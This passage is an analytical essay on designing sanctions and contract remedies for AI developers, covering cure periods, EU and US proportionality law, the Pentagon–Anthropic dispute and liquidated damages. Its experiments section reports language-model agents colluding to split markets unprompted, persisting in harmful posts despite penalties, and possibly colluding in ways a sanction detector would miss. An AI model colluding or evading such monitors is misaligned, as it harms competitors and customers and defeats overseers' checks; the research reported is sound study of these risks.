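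The schedule should also list the circumstances in which the authority can skip steps, such as deliberate breach, concealment and danger of irreversible harm. Otherwise, a developer could complain that it was entitled to a warning, and an authority anxious to avoid a court case might give it one.

### Cure periods and the Texas law

A cure period lets a company avoid the sanction by correcting the breach in time. In effect, the first sanction is zero for any company that responds to a warning.

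Blundell and colleagues illustrate the attraction with a simple two-period model. A plant has an accidental violation in the first period and can pay for a repair. A fine for the accident achieves nothing, because it comes too late to prevent it. If the regulator fines only plants that did not attempt a repair, plants have the same reason to invest in one, and those that try pay no fine even if the repair fails.

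The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives companies a 60-day cure period. Among other things, the Act prohibits companies from developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage violence or self-harm, or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the Act, and must first send the company a notice. The attorney general cannot sue if, within the 60 days, the company cures the violation, documents how it did so and changes its internal policies as needed to prevent another.

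If the company does not cure the violation, a court can impose a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable one. A continuing violation can cost between $2,000 and $40,000 a day. Separating curable from incurable violations grades penalties by gravity, though the Act leaves the court to decide which violations are curable. Breaking the written statement that a company submits to show it has cured a violation falls into the lower band. This is a strange choice for marginal deterrence, because a company that abuses its chance to cure faces the same penalty range as one that never used it.

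With a cure period of this kind, the fictional developer could release the model early, wait for a notice, and have the evaluation done within 60 days. It would keep the €90 million and pay no fine, so no chance of sanction, however high, would deter it.

Cure periods therefore suit breaches that bring little profit and that the company can fully reverse, such as a missing document. For a skipped evaluation, the schedule could exclude a cure or require the developer to surrender the early revenue as part of the cure. It could also let a company use the cure period only once in several years for the same type of breach, and give more generous terms to a company that reports its own breach before anyone else notices.

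### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers have begun to test graduated sanctions on AI agents in simulated markets. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had language models run two competing firms that sold the same two products. Each round, the firms chose how much of each product to make. Models in this position often divide the market without being told to collude, with each firm concentrating on one product.

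The researchers published a schedule of sanctions in a machine-readable file. One program looked for signs of collusion in the firms' output, and another applied the sanctions. A firm first received a warning. It could then be fined 35%, 75% and finally 100% of its profit for the round, and be suspended from the market if it persisted. Warnings and suspensions expired. A fined firm could earn credits by competing properly for two rounds and use them to reduce its fine level.

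The experiment used three models, alone and in mixed pairs, and tested each set of rules in 90 runs. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, in 44.4% when the prompt only prohibited collusion, and in 5.6% with the published sanctions. Results improved for all six combinations of models. The researchers chose the settings after pilot runs and fixed them before the main experiment, which makes the comparison more convincing.

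However, the experiment had no group with flat sanctions, so it cannot show that gradation was responsible. A single large fine might have worked as well. The firms received 427 fines, 303 warnings and 12 suspensions, so fines contributed at least as much as warnings. The measure of collusion also relied on the same market features as the sanctions, and a cleverer firm might have colluded without triggering the sanctions. The detector had access to every firm's output, whereas no regulator can see all of a developer's tests.

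Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, adapted the same schedule for a market in which 18 agents bartered three goods. An agent could take another's goods and deliver nothing in return. Offenders got a warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6 points, then a three-round suspension. They moved back down the schedule after two clean rounds. During the simulation, the researchers added agents programmed always to cheat, until these made up 16 of the 34 agents.

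Over 200 rounds, honest agents earned an average of 1,288 points with the graduated sanctions and 1,209 without any formal system. They earned 1,556 when they could hand a trade to a neutral mediator that carried it out for both sides and made cheating impossible. They earned the least, 685, when agents could pay to punish each other.

Each figure comes from a single run, so the small advantage of the graduated sanctions could be luck. The programmed cheats could not respond to threats, so sanctions could only limit the damage they did. The first fine was also lower than the 3 points an agent gained from consuming one stolen unit. Still, the mediator's success suggests it is worth asking whether a breach can be made impossible before designing a punishment for it. Giving an evaluator the release key to a model would be a comparable arrangement.

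Other experiments suggest that the size of a sanction matters for AI agents too. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a pricing game in which a language model acting as a "warden" fined firms, generally by a few percent of profit. On a scale where 0 is full competition and 1 is a perfect monopoly, the firms' extra profits fell only from 0.44 to 0.39, well within the margin of error. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found that a warning in the prompt reduced overpricing but did not end it, while deducting expected damages from the firms' profits brought prices close to the competitive level. Neither experiment used graduated sanctions, but both give reason to doubt that a warning or a token fine will achieve much by itself.

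Some agents continue their misconduct even when penalties lower their scores. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents competed for points by choosing content to post online, and lost points when the system removed a harmful post. They kept choosing harmful content at high rates whether or not they had just received a penalty, although nine of the ten would have scored higher without harmful content.

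Simulated agents are also a poor guide to how people would react. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) repeated an experiment in which people contribute to a shared fund and can pay to punish those who give too little. The option to punish raised human contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but lowered the agents' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. A schedule that works on language models in a simulated market might therefore fail with the managers of an AI company, or vice versa. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) reasonably recommends treating principles from human institutions as hypotheses to test on agents.

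### An untested proposal for agents that forget

In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) proposes graduated sanctions for AI agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base. Offending agents would first receive warnings, then limits on how often they could contribute, then a suspension of privileges, and eventually a ban. The sanction would depend on how serious the violations were as well as how often they were repeated, with serious violations such as secret coordination counting for more than poor content.

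Many agents keep no memory between sessions, so they cannot learn from an earlier warning. Johnson's system would therefore enforce the restrictions itself and let agents and their operators look up an agent's current status. At higher levels it would also notify the operator, who can repair or pause the agent. The sanctions would deter operators who pay attention, and they would still contain an agent whose operator ignored them.

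The proposal also separates malfunction from misconduct. An agent that makes random errors would go into quarantine, where its votes carry less weight and its contributions wait longer for review. Quarantine would not count towards heavier sanctions unless the operator failed to repair the agent within a set time. The proposal would treat an agent whose errors follow a consistent pattern as hostile. The distinction could be hard to apply, because a software bug can produce consistent errors and a hostile agent can add random ones.

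Johnson simulated the system with 100 agents. Under moderate adversity, the system accepted contributions with a precision of 0.826, compared with 0.791 for a simple majority vote. But the simulation never used the graduated sanctions, so this improvement came from other parts of the design, especially a rule that kept votes secret until everyone had voted.

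## Testing whether a remedy is proportionate

A sanction heavy enough to deter a breach can still be unlawful if it is heavier than the breach justifies. EU courts can examine closely whether a sanction is proportionate. US courts rarely strike down a fine for its size alone, but they expect companies to have had fair warning of the penalties they might face.

### The EU test

EU courts apply a three-part test to a measure that burdens a person or company. The measure must be suitable, meaning that it can achieve a legitimate aim. It must also be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would achieve the aim as well. Even then, its disadvantages must not be excessive compared with the aim. The Court of Justice set out these steps in Fedesa (1990), when it upheld a ban on certain hormones in livestock farming.

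A later case about undeclared cash shows how a fixed tariff can fail the test. EU law required travellers to declare €10,000 or more when they entered the EU. Hungary fined those who didn't, at a rate that rose to 60% of the cash for amounts above €50,000. In Chmielewski (2015), the Court held that a 60% fine went beyond what was necessary to enforce a duty to declare, even though Hungary had graduated its tariff. The fine was meant to punish the missing declaration, and officials who suspected a crime could detain the cash while they investigated. By the same reasoning, a fine for skipping a safety evaluation should reflect how serious it is to skip one, without assuming that the model was dangerous.

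The AI Act also applies proportionality to the duties themselves. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes a range from outright bans, through detailed controls on high-risk systems and simple transparency rules, to no requirements for most AI. The fine ceilings follow this scale only roughly. Many duties for high-risk systems have the same 3% ceiling as the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot, so the authority has to reflect most of the difference between them in the fine it sets.

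### When dissuasive and proportionate pull apart

Fines under the Act must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The Court of Justice used this formula in 1989, when it ruled against Greece for failing to pursue people who had passed off Yugoslav maize as Greek to avoid an import levy. An effective penalty works in practice, and a dissuasive one makes the breach unattractive.

These demands can conflict if few breaches come to light. If the fictional developer's chance of sanction were 5% instead of 30%, its fine would have to exceed €1.8 billion instead of €300 million. The larger sum is 20 times the gain, 9% of the developer's turnover and three times the legal maximum. The skipped evaluation is equally serious in both cases, so a judge who compares the fine with the breach has no obvious reason to accept the larger sum. The developer could also object that it was being fined for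 the 19 breaches in 20 that nobody caught.

Raising the chance of sanction is usually better than defending an enormous fine. A public certificate for every evaluated model might raise that chance from 5% to 30%, which would cut the necessary fine by five sixths, but it would also burden developers that never break the rules. A schedule can reserve its highest fines for companies that hid a breach, because concealment is part of their own conduct. A company that reports itself gives up its chance of escaping sanction, so a fine slightly above its gain from the breach would leave it with no profit.

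### Which factors a schedule can settle in advance

Article 99(7) lists factors that authorities must consider, as appropriate, when deciding whether to fine a company and how much. They appear below in their July 2026 wording, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), with a suggested division between what a drafter could settle beforehand and what has to wait.

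| Factor in Article 99(7) | Possible in advance | Only after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and its consequences, including the system's purpose, people affected and damage | A grade for each kind of breach and an increase for each month | The actual damage and number of people affected |
| (b), (c) Earlier fines for the same infringement, or under other laws for the same conduct | A rule for deducting them | Whether the conduct really was the same |
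| (d) Size, turnover and market share | Turnover bands | The company's figures and the relevant market |
| (e) Other aggravating or mitigating factors, such as financial gain | A multiple of the gain | The gain itself, and circumstances nobody foresaw |
| (f) Cooperation with the authorities | A reduction for specified steps | Whether the company's help was genuine |
| (g) Responsibility, given the company's technical and organisational measures | A list of expected measures | Whether the company applied them properly |
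| (h) How the authority learned of the infringement | A reduction for self-reporting | Who reported it, and when |
| (i) Intent or negligence | A different multiple for each | What the company's staff knew and intended |
| (j) Action to reduce harm to the people affected | A reduction for prompt action | Whether the action helped |

An authority can therefore publish the weight of almost every factor in advance and establish the facts after a breach. Self-reporting is the easiest factor to reduce to a formula, because a dated message provides most of the evidence needed. Gravity is the hardest, because two companies can skip the same test on models that pose very different dangers.

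Article 101 has a much shorter list: the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, proportionality and appropriateness, and the provider's commitments to the Commission or in a code of practice. The Commission could announce in advance how much credit a provider gets for signing a code, but would have to judge afterwards whether the provider kept its commitments. The Article doesn't specify whether breaking a commitment should increase the fine, and it doesn't mention self-reporting, cooperation or financial gain. The Commission could probably consider these factors under "appropriateness", but a provider deciding whether to report its own breach has no assurance that doing so will reduce its fine.

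Intent or negligence is only one factor among many under Article 99, whereas Article 101 makes it a condition of any fine.

### The rules for smaller companies

Article 99(6) gives small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, the lower of the two possible ceilings on fines. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus added Article 99(6a), which extends this to "small mid-caps" for most breaches and for misleading the authorities, but not for prohibited practices.

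According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a small mid-cap is a company that is too large to count as small or medium-sized but has fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. A company with a turnover of €200 million can still qualify if its balance sheet is no more than €129 million. The table compares the maximum fines.

| Company | Article 99: prohibited practices | Article 99: most other duties | Article 101: model providers |
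|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm, turnover €20 million | €1.4 million (7% of turnover) | €0.6 million (3%) | €15 million (75%) |
| Small mid-cap, turnover €200 million | €35 million (17.5%) | €6 million (3%) | €15 million (7.5%) |
| Larger company, turnover €200 million | €35 million (17.5%) | €15 million (7.5%) | €15 million (7.5%) |

The second and third companies sell the same amount, but one may have 700 employees and the other 800. For most duties, those extra employees raise the ceiling from €6 million to €15 million. A sliding scale would have avoided this jump.

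Relief for small firms also weakens deterrence. At a 30% chance of sanction, the small firm's maximum fine of €1.4 million for a prohibited practice deters only violations that would earn it up to €420,000. A small company selling a banned system could easily make more.

In the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, Article 101 sets no lower ceiling on fines for smaller model providers and, unlike Article 99(1), has no instruction to consider smaller companies' economic viability. Stricter treatment of model providers may be justified, since a small company can release a model that does great damage. But a €15 million fine would take three quarters of the yearly turnover of a firm with €20 million in sales, and the Commission would find that hard to justify for anything less than a very serious breach. The general duty of proportionality should protect small providers from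 the worst outcomes, but it does not help them predict what they would pay.

### The American limits

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids excessive fines. The leading case, United States v. Bajakajian (1998), resembles the Hungarian one. Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it, and the government sought to take it all. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that a punitive forfeiture is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offence. The money was lawful, and the failure to report it had deprived the government only of information. The federal sentencing guidelines capped the fine for the offence at $5,000, so the forfeiture would have been about 71 times as large.

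This test is easier to satisfy than the EU's, because the government doesn't have to show that a smaller fine would have been insufficient. It also gives weight to the legislature's view of an offence, which makes a fine within a published ceiling easier to defend. California's maximum fine is tiny compared with a covered developer's revenue, so it is unlikely to fail the test.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether the Excessive Fines Clause protects companies. Colorado's highest court held in 2019 that it does, in a case about a small company that had let its workers' compensation insurance lapse. The company's daily fines had added up to $841,200. The court held that judges should compare each day's fine with the offence, rather than look only at the total, and could consider the company's ability to pay. Under this approach, a modest daily fine could be upheld even if the total became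 very large.

The constitutional guarantee of due process also requires fair notice of how severe a penalty could be. In BMW v. Gore (1996), a buyer had discovered that his new car was repainted before the sale. Alabama's courts awarded him $4,000 in compensation and, after an appeal, $2 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court overturned the punitive award, partly because BMW could not have expected it. The state's maximum civil fine for similar conduct was $2,000. Publishing a maximum penalty in advance gives a company much of this notice.

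Companies also need notice of what a rule forbids. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside penalties of about $1.24 million against ABC television stations for showing brief nudity, because the regulator had adopted its stricter policy only after the broadcast. An AI developer could make a similar argument if a regulator reinterpreted a vague duty and applied the new reading to an earlier release. The argument would be weaker if the developer had written the vague duty itself, as can happen under California's law.

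### Applying the test to the skipped evaluation

Suppose an authority is considering whether to fine the fictional developer €300 million, order it to complete the evaluation, or impose a three-month withdrawal of the model. Which is proportionate depends on what the authority is trying to achieve.

The fine is suitable for deterrence, and a smaller one would not be enough if the chance of sanction is 30%. If the chance is actually 50%, the developer could argue that any fine much above €180 million is unnecessary. But a court is unlikely to demand a precise estimate of that chance, since nobody can measure it. The fine would probably not be excessive, because the breach was deliberate and the amount is 1.5% of turnover and half the legal maximum. Customers would hardly notice it unless the developer raised its prices.

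The corrective order supplies the missing evidence, is the mildest measure and does the least harm to customers. It is a very weak deterrent, because the developer pays for a test it already owed and keeps the €90 million. If the authority wants to deter future breaches, the developer cannot show that the fine is unnecessary by pointing to the order, because a measure counts as a milder alternative only if it would serve the same aim.

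Withdrawing the model is suitable for containing danger, but here the authority knows only that nobody has tested it. If the developer sells €1 billion of access a year in the market concerned, a three-month withdrawal costs it €250 million in sales. Its customers broke no rule, but they would lose about €333 million in sales, more than the proposed fine, if each euro they spend on the model supports four euros of their own sales and they need a month to switch to another supplier.

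Three months is also hard to justify when the evaluation could take as little as 20 working days. A cautious authority could stop the developer from taking on new customers until the results arrived, then lift or extend the restriction depending on what they showed. But even a long withdrawal could be proportionate, despite the customers' losses, if there were evidence of grave danger, such as an official test showing that the model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

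For a skipped test with no sign of danger, the best combination is probably the order, the temporary limit on new customers and the fine. The authority should also check the combined burden, because three measures that are each reasonable can be excessive together.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, imposed a much heavier measure on Anthropic after a dispute had begun. The department wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute was over new contract terms, not a breach of the old ones.

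On 24 February Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, his department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic was therefore warned, but the two consequences were nearly opposite, since the first treated the company as a threat to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Formal designations followed in early March under two procurement laws.

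Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that its terms would give it a veto over operations, and that its increasingly hostile statements to the press added to the risk. The government later stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could control a model after deployment. It argued instead that Anthropic might put hidden flaws into a future version, and that the department could no longer trust the company.

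On 27 August the California court ruled against the two public orders and one of the designations. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. It also found that officials had given the company no chance to answer their concerns beforehand, although Anthropic could easily have corrected their misunderstanding about its access to deployed models. The law behind this designation has its own version of the necessity test, which requires the secretary to determine in writing that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Hegseth had stated this, but nothing in the record showed that the department had examined any alternatives. The government conceded that it had no statutory basis for barring contractors from all business with Anthropic.

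On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the second law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that this includes training a model to refuse certain tasks, whatever the motive. It accepted that the department could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system, which would be slow and expensive. It also held that a hearing after the exclusion was enough because the government needed to act quickly. The majority concluded that the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements, had led to the exclusion. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

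Both courts considered whether a milder measure would have worked. Anthropic's lawyer had suggested at the appeal hearing that the government could simply not buy the model (*Bloomberg's Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The company had also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department's best answer was that ending its own contract would not remove Claude from its contractors' products. The California court replied that the memorandum had not mentioned this concern and that ordinary procurement rules already appeared to deal with risky subcontractors. The California court's reasoning on necessity is more persuasive, because wanting a clean break explains why the department wanted to stop using Claude but not why it needed the designation to do so.

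The surviving designation also affects contractors, which may not use Anthropic's products in their work for the department. National Law Review notes that it is unclear whether this covers, for example, accounting software that contains Claude. Some contractors may remove the products entirely to be safe. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

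On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

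## Fixing remedies by contract

A public authority has to keep its sanctions proportionate partly because it imposes them on companies that may never have agreed to them. Companies can also agree on a remedy by contract, usually liquidated damages, a fixed sum that one party must pay the other for breaking a particular promise. For example, a hospital that buys access to the fictional developer's model could require the developer to pay €2 million if it supplies a version without an evaluator's certificate.

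Under such a clause, the hospital has to prove only the breach, and not how much the missing evaluation cost it, which may be impossible to prove if the model has not yet harmed anyone. The developer also benefits, because it knows in advance what it would owe.

Courts in many countries still refuse to enforce some of these clauses because they think contract law should give people the benefit of a promise, or its value in money, and should not punish whoever broke it. The English rule began with a type of bond that was common by the early 16th century. One person promised to pay a large sum unless they performed some other duty. If they failed to perform it, the holder of the bond could claim the whole sum without proving any loss. The courts of equity, which softened the strict law, treated the bond as security and limited the holder to actual losses, interest and costs. The UK Supreme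 Court recounted this history in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015) and called the modern rule "an ancient, haphazardly constructed edifice".

### From Dunlop to ParkingEye

Dunlop (1915) was the leading case for a century. The tyre manufacturer Dunlop supplied a garage that agreed not to sell below list price, and to pay £5 for every tyre, cover or tube it sold in breach of the agreement. The garage sold below list price, and the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, made it pay.

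One of the judges, Lord Dunedin, suggested four tests. A sum is a penalty if it is extravagant compared with the greatest loss that could conceivably follow from the breach. It is also a penalty if the breach is only a failure to pay money and the sum is larger than the debt. A single sum for several breaches of varying gravity is presumed to be a penalty, though the party claiming it can argue otherwise. But a sum is not a penalty merely because nobody could have estimated the loss precisely.

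Later courts applied these tests almost like a statute, and usually asked whether the sum was a genuine estimate of the loss. That approach is hard to reconcile with Dunlop itself, because the company lost nothing directly when the garage sold one tube a shilling too cheaply. Lord Atkinson, another of the judges, gave the better explanation that Dunlop was protecting its whole distribution system from undercutting, and that £5 was not out of proportion to that interest.

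In 2015 the UK Supreme Court adopted this broader reasoning in two cases decided together. In the first, Talal El Makdessi had sold Cavendish a controlling stake in the largest advertising group in the Middle East. Under the contract, if he later competed with the business, he would lose the last two instalments of the price, and Cavendish could buy his remaining shares at a value that excluded goodwill. He did compete. In the second case, Mr Beavis parked at a retail park for almost an hour over the two-hour limit, and ParkingEye, which managed the car park, demanded £85.

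The court held that a remedy for breach is a penalty if the burden it imposes is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the innocent party" in having the promise performed. That interest can go beyond compensation, but it cannot be a wish to punish.

The court upheld both remedies. The advertising group's value depended on Makdessi's loyalty, which no court could value in money, and experienced lawyers had negotiated the terms for six months. The judges presumed that the parties to such a contract knew best what was legitimate. In the parking case, the owners of the retail park wanted to free up spaces for other shoppers, and ParkingEye needed income to run the scheme. The notices were clear, and the charge was in line with practice elsewhere. Lord Toulson dissented in that case because he doubted that a consumer negotiating on equal terms would have agreed to pay.

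A more recent case shows how much a commercial lender can charge after a default. According to HFW's *English Court of Appeal upholds 4% monthly default interest*, London Credit lent about £1.88 million to a company owned by Ali and Nuray Houssein. The interest rate was 1% a month, rising to 4% on default (CMS, *Court of Appeal puts default interest rate clause to the test*, 2024), so a month's interest on the original loan would rise from about £18,800 to £75,200. The trial judge struck out the higher rate as a penalty, but in 2024 the Court of Appeal overturned that finding and sent the question back to him. He then upheld the rate, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2026 (Fountain Court, *Court of Appeal upholds decision on the enforceability of a default interest*, 2026). Expert witnesses had put the rate at the upper end of market practice.

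The hospital could make a good case under this test. It has patients to protect and legal duties of its own, so its interest in a tested model is greater than any loss it could prove. However, it could not use the €300 million fine that a regulator would need to make up for undiscovered breaches, because it pays €10 million a year for the model and would struggle to show a legitimate interest of that size. The hospital should also set separate sums for a late report and a missing certificate, given the old presumption against charging the same amount for both.

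### Making the remedy part of the price

The English penalty rule covers only remedies for breach, so drafters have a way to avoid it. If a contract obliges a developer to obtain a certificate and makes it pay €2 million for failing to do so, a court can examine whether the €2 million is a penalty. The contract could instead impose no such duty and set a price of €8 million for an uncertified model and €10 million for a certified one. The €2 million difference is then part of the agreed price, and the rule does not apply. Judges look at the substance of a clause rather than its label, so the parties have to intend a real choice between the two products.

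A contract that lets the developer supply an untested model at a lower price is worse for safety than one that requires the test, because the hospital could not complain of a breach or demand the evaluation. A hospital that wants the test rather than a discount needs a contract that makes testing a duty.

The parties also have to consider which country's law governs the contract. Australia's highest court decided in 2012 that judges could review some burdensome payments even when nobody had breached the contract. The UK Supreme Court declined to follow that decision, warning that courts would end up reviewing many ordinary commercial terms.

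### The American and German rules

In the United States, the usual starting point is section 356 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law that courts often follow. The agreed sum must be reasonable in light of the anticipated or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. If the sum is unreasonably large, the court will not enforce it. The test does not separately consider a legitimate interest beyond the loss, so an American hospital would have to defend its €2 million as an estimate of harm.

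German law, by contrast, allows contractual penalties. Under section 343 of the Civil Code, a court can reduce a disproportionate penalty to an appropriate amount if the party that owes it asks. Section 348 of the Commercial Code removes this protection from merchants who promised the penalty in the course of business. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, such a merchant can still invoke the general duty of good faith.

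Suppose that the fictional developer skips the evaluation, the hospital loses €1 million, and the contract sets damages at €2 million:

| Law | Likely result |
|---|---|
| England | The hospital gets €2 million if its legitimate interest justifies the sum. Otherwise the clause fails and it has to prove its loss. |
| United States | The hospital gets €2 million only if the sum was reasonable given the likely or actual loss. Otherwise it has to prove its loss. |
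| Germany, ordinary debtor | The court may reduce the €2 million if it is disproportionate. |
| Germany, merchant | The hospital probably gets €2 million if the parties negotiated the clause individually. |

The last row is less useful to AI customers than it looks because many companies buy AI services on standard terms, which German courts control much more strictly than negotiated ones. In one construction case, Germany's highest civil court capped a standard-form penalty at about 5% of the contract price.

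Under English or American law, a customer that sets the agreed sum too high risks losing the whole clause and having to prove its loss. A German court can reduce the sum and enforce the rest. The German approach is safer for a remedy schedule, though it makes the final amount less certain.

### What AI suppliers offer their customers

Standard AI contracts seldom come near these limits, because their fixed payments are small. The most common is the service credit, a discount on the bill when a service is unavailable. In 2025, Amazon's service agreement for Bedrock, which gives businesses access to AI models, set a target of 99.9% availability each month. A customer could claim 10% of the month's charges if availability was below 99.9%, 25% if it was below 99%, and 100% if it was below 95%.

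Suppose a customer spends $100,000 on the service in a 30-day month and it fails completely for ten hours. The service was available for 710 of 720 hours, or 98.6%, so the customer can claim $25,000. The customer could claim $10,000 for a seven-hour failure and nothing for a 40-minute one.

The credit was normally the customer's sole remedy for an outage. A customer that lost $400,000 in sales during the ten-hour failure would still get only $25,000. A service credit therefore protects the supplier from large claims at least as much as it compensates the customer.

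Other clauses limit what a customer can recover. The standard business terms of both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 capped each company's total liability, with some exceptions, at what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. A customer that paid $1.2 million a year could recover no more than that for most breaches, however large its losses. The penalty rule does not apply to these caps, since it deals only with sums that are too high. Other rules, such as the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, can invalidate some unreasonable limits.

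Both companies also offered an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses from certain claims. They agreed to defend business customers against some lawsuits alleging that the service infringed intellectual property. This promise is valuable because copyright claims can be large and customers cannot check what a model was trained on. Customers also cannot check a developer's safety tests, but none of these standard clauses fixed a payment for skipping a test.

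When standard terms do attach a consequence to a safety breach, it often falls on the customer. For example, NVIDIA's older model licence ends automatically if a user disables a guardrail without a suitable replacement.

Service credits are easy to administer because logs record when a service was down. A missing certificate would be just as easy to record, so a supplier could offer a credit of, say, 25% of the monthly bill for every month it supplies an uncertified model. The contract should specify whether the customer gets a credit when the supplier shuts down a model for safety reasons. Otherwise, a supplier that acts responsibly might owe its customers more than one that leaves a dangerous model running.

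### The US government's decommissioning clause

The US government is a large enough customer to set its own contract terms. In July 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14319 told federal agencies to buy only large language models that followed two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A vendor that did not comply would have a reasonable time to correct the problem. If the agency then ended the contract for noncompliance, the vendor would pay the decommissioning costs. The order fixed the type of remedy in advance, but the amount would depend on the actual cost of decommissioning.

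In December, the budget office then issued guidance telling agencies to make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment" (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). This would help an agency end the contract if a vendor refused to correct a breach. The guidance does not mention decommissioning costs, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

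The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, proposed a clause in March 2026 that made vendors liable for "reasonable decommissioning costs", with no cap and no chance to correct the breach. A revised draft in June added a cap, written notice and a chance to correct the breach, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The June draft also required the government to disclose enough information for the vendor to understand the complaint.

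GSA issued the final clause on 28 September. It caps a vendor's liability for decommissioning at 25% of the affected order, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. If an agency spends $8 million removing a model bought under a $20 million order, the vendor pays at most $5 million.

A cap based on price works badly when the model is cheap but other systems depend on it. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1. A vendor could owe at most 25 cents under the new clause on an order at that price.

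The final clause changed the duty as well as the remedy. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), it replaces the earlier principles with a single obligation to use reasonable efforts to make the model accurate and objective. This is fairer to vendors, since no language model is always truthful, but it makes a breach harder to prove. An inaccurate answer is no longer enough, because the agency has to show that the vendor didn't make reasonable efforts to prevent it.

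The clause took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations, and officials can add it to existing contracts. It also requires vendors to report a material violation within 72 hours of learning about it (MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*). GSA still plans a formal rulemaking, so the terms may change again. No agency appears to have charged a vendor for decommissioning yet, but the clause is less than two months old.

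### A contract with remedies for governance promises

The US Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) shows that a contract can attach stated consequences to governance promises. This letter to the department's contracting officers includes a clause requiring vendors to test for bias, document known limitations, give notice of important model changes, and check every year that the system still complies.

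If a vendor materially fails to meet these duties, the department can send it a written notice. The vendor then has a set period to submit and carry out, at its own expense, an acceptable plan to correct the failure. If it does not, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, suspend particular AI functions, record the failure in the vendor's performance evaluation, or use other remedies, including termination. A vendor with a bad evaluation can lose future government contracts, so the evaluation may be the most serious threat to a company that depends on them.

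These are graduated sanctions in a contract, and the first steps are mild enough for the department to use often. The clause also extends to subcontractors. But it sets no fixed sums, leaves the length of the cure period blank, and omits the decommissioning charge that the executive order called for. The department itself judges whether the vendor has complied, which gives it an advantage in any dispute over a vague duty such as neutrality. The clause does not yet apply to the department's management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of its national laboratories.

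### Bauer's three limits on a pledge

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Andreas Bauer, September 2026) examines how much an AI provider has to promise to pay before a client can trust it to keep people capable of stepping in when the AI fails. Clients cannot see whether the provider has maintained that capability, so they look at how much it is willing to pay if it hasn't.

Let *v* be the client's loss, *θ* the chance that the client can prove the failure, and *L* the promised payment. The client gets *L* only if it can prove its case, so its average recovery is *θL*. To cover the loss on average, the payment has to be at least *v*/*θ*. It must also be no more than the provider can pay, *K*, and no more than a court will enforce. If the court allows up to *m* times the loss, a workable pledge has to satisfy

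*v*/*θ* ≤ *L* ≤ min(*K*, *mv*).

Suppose the loss is €1 million and the client can prove it half the time. The pledge has to be at least €2 million to cover the loss on average. A court that allows only compensation will enforce €1 million, so the client recovers €500,000 on average. Even if a court would enforce the full €2 million, a provider with only €1.5 million could not pay it.

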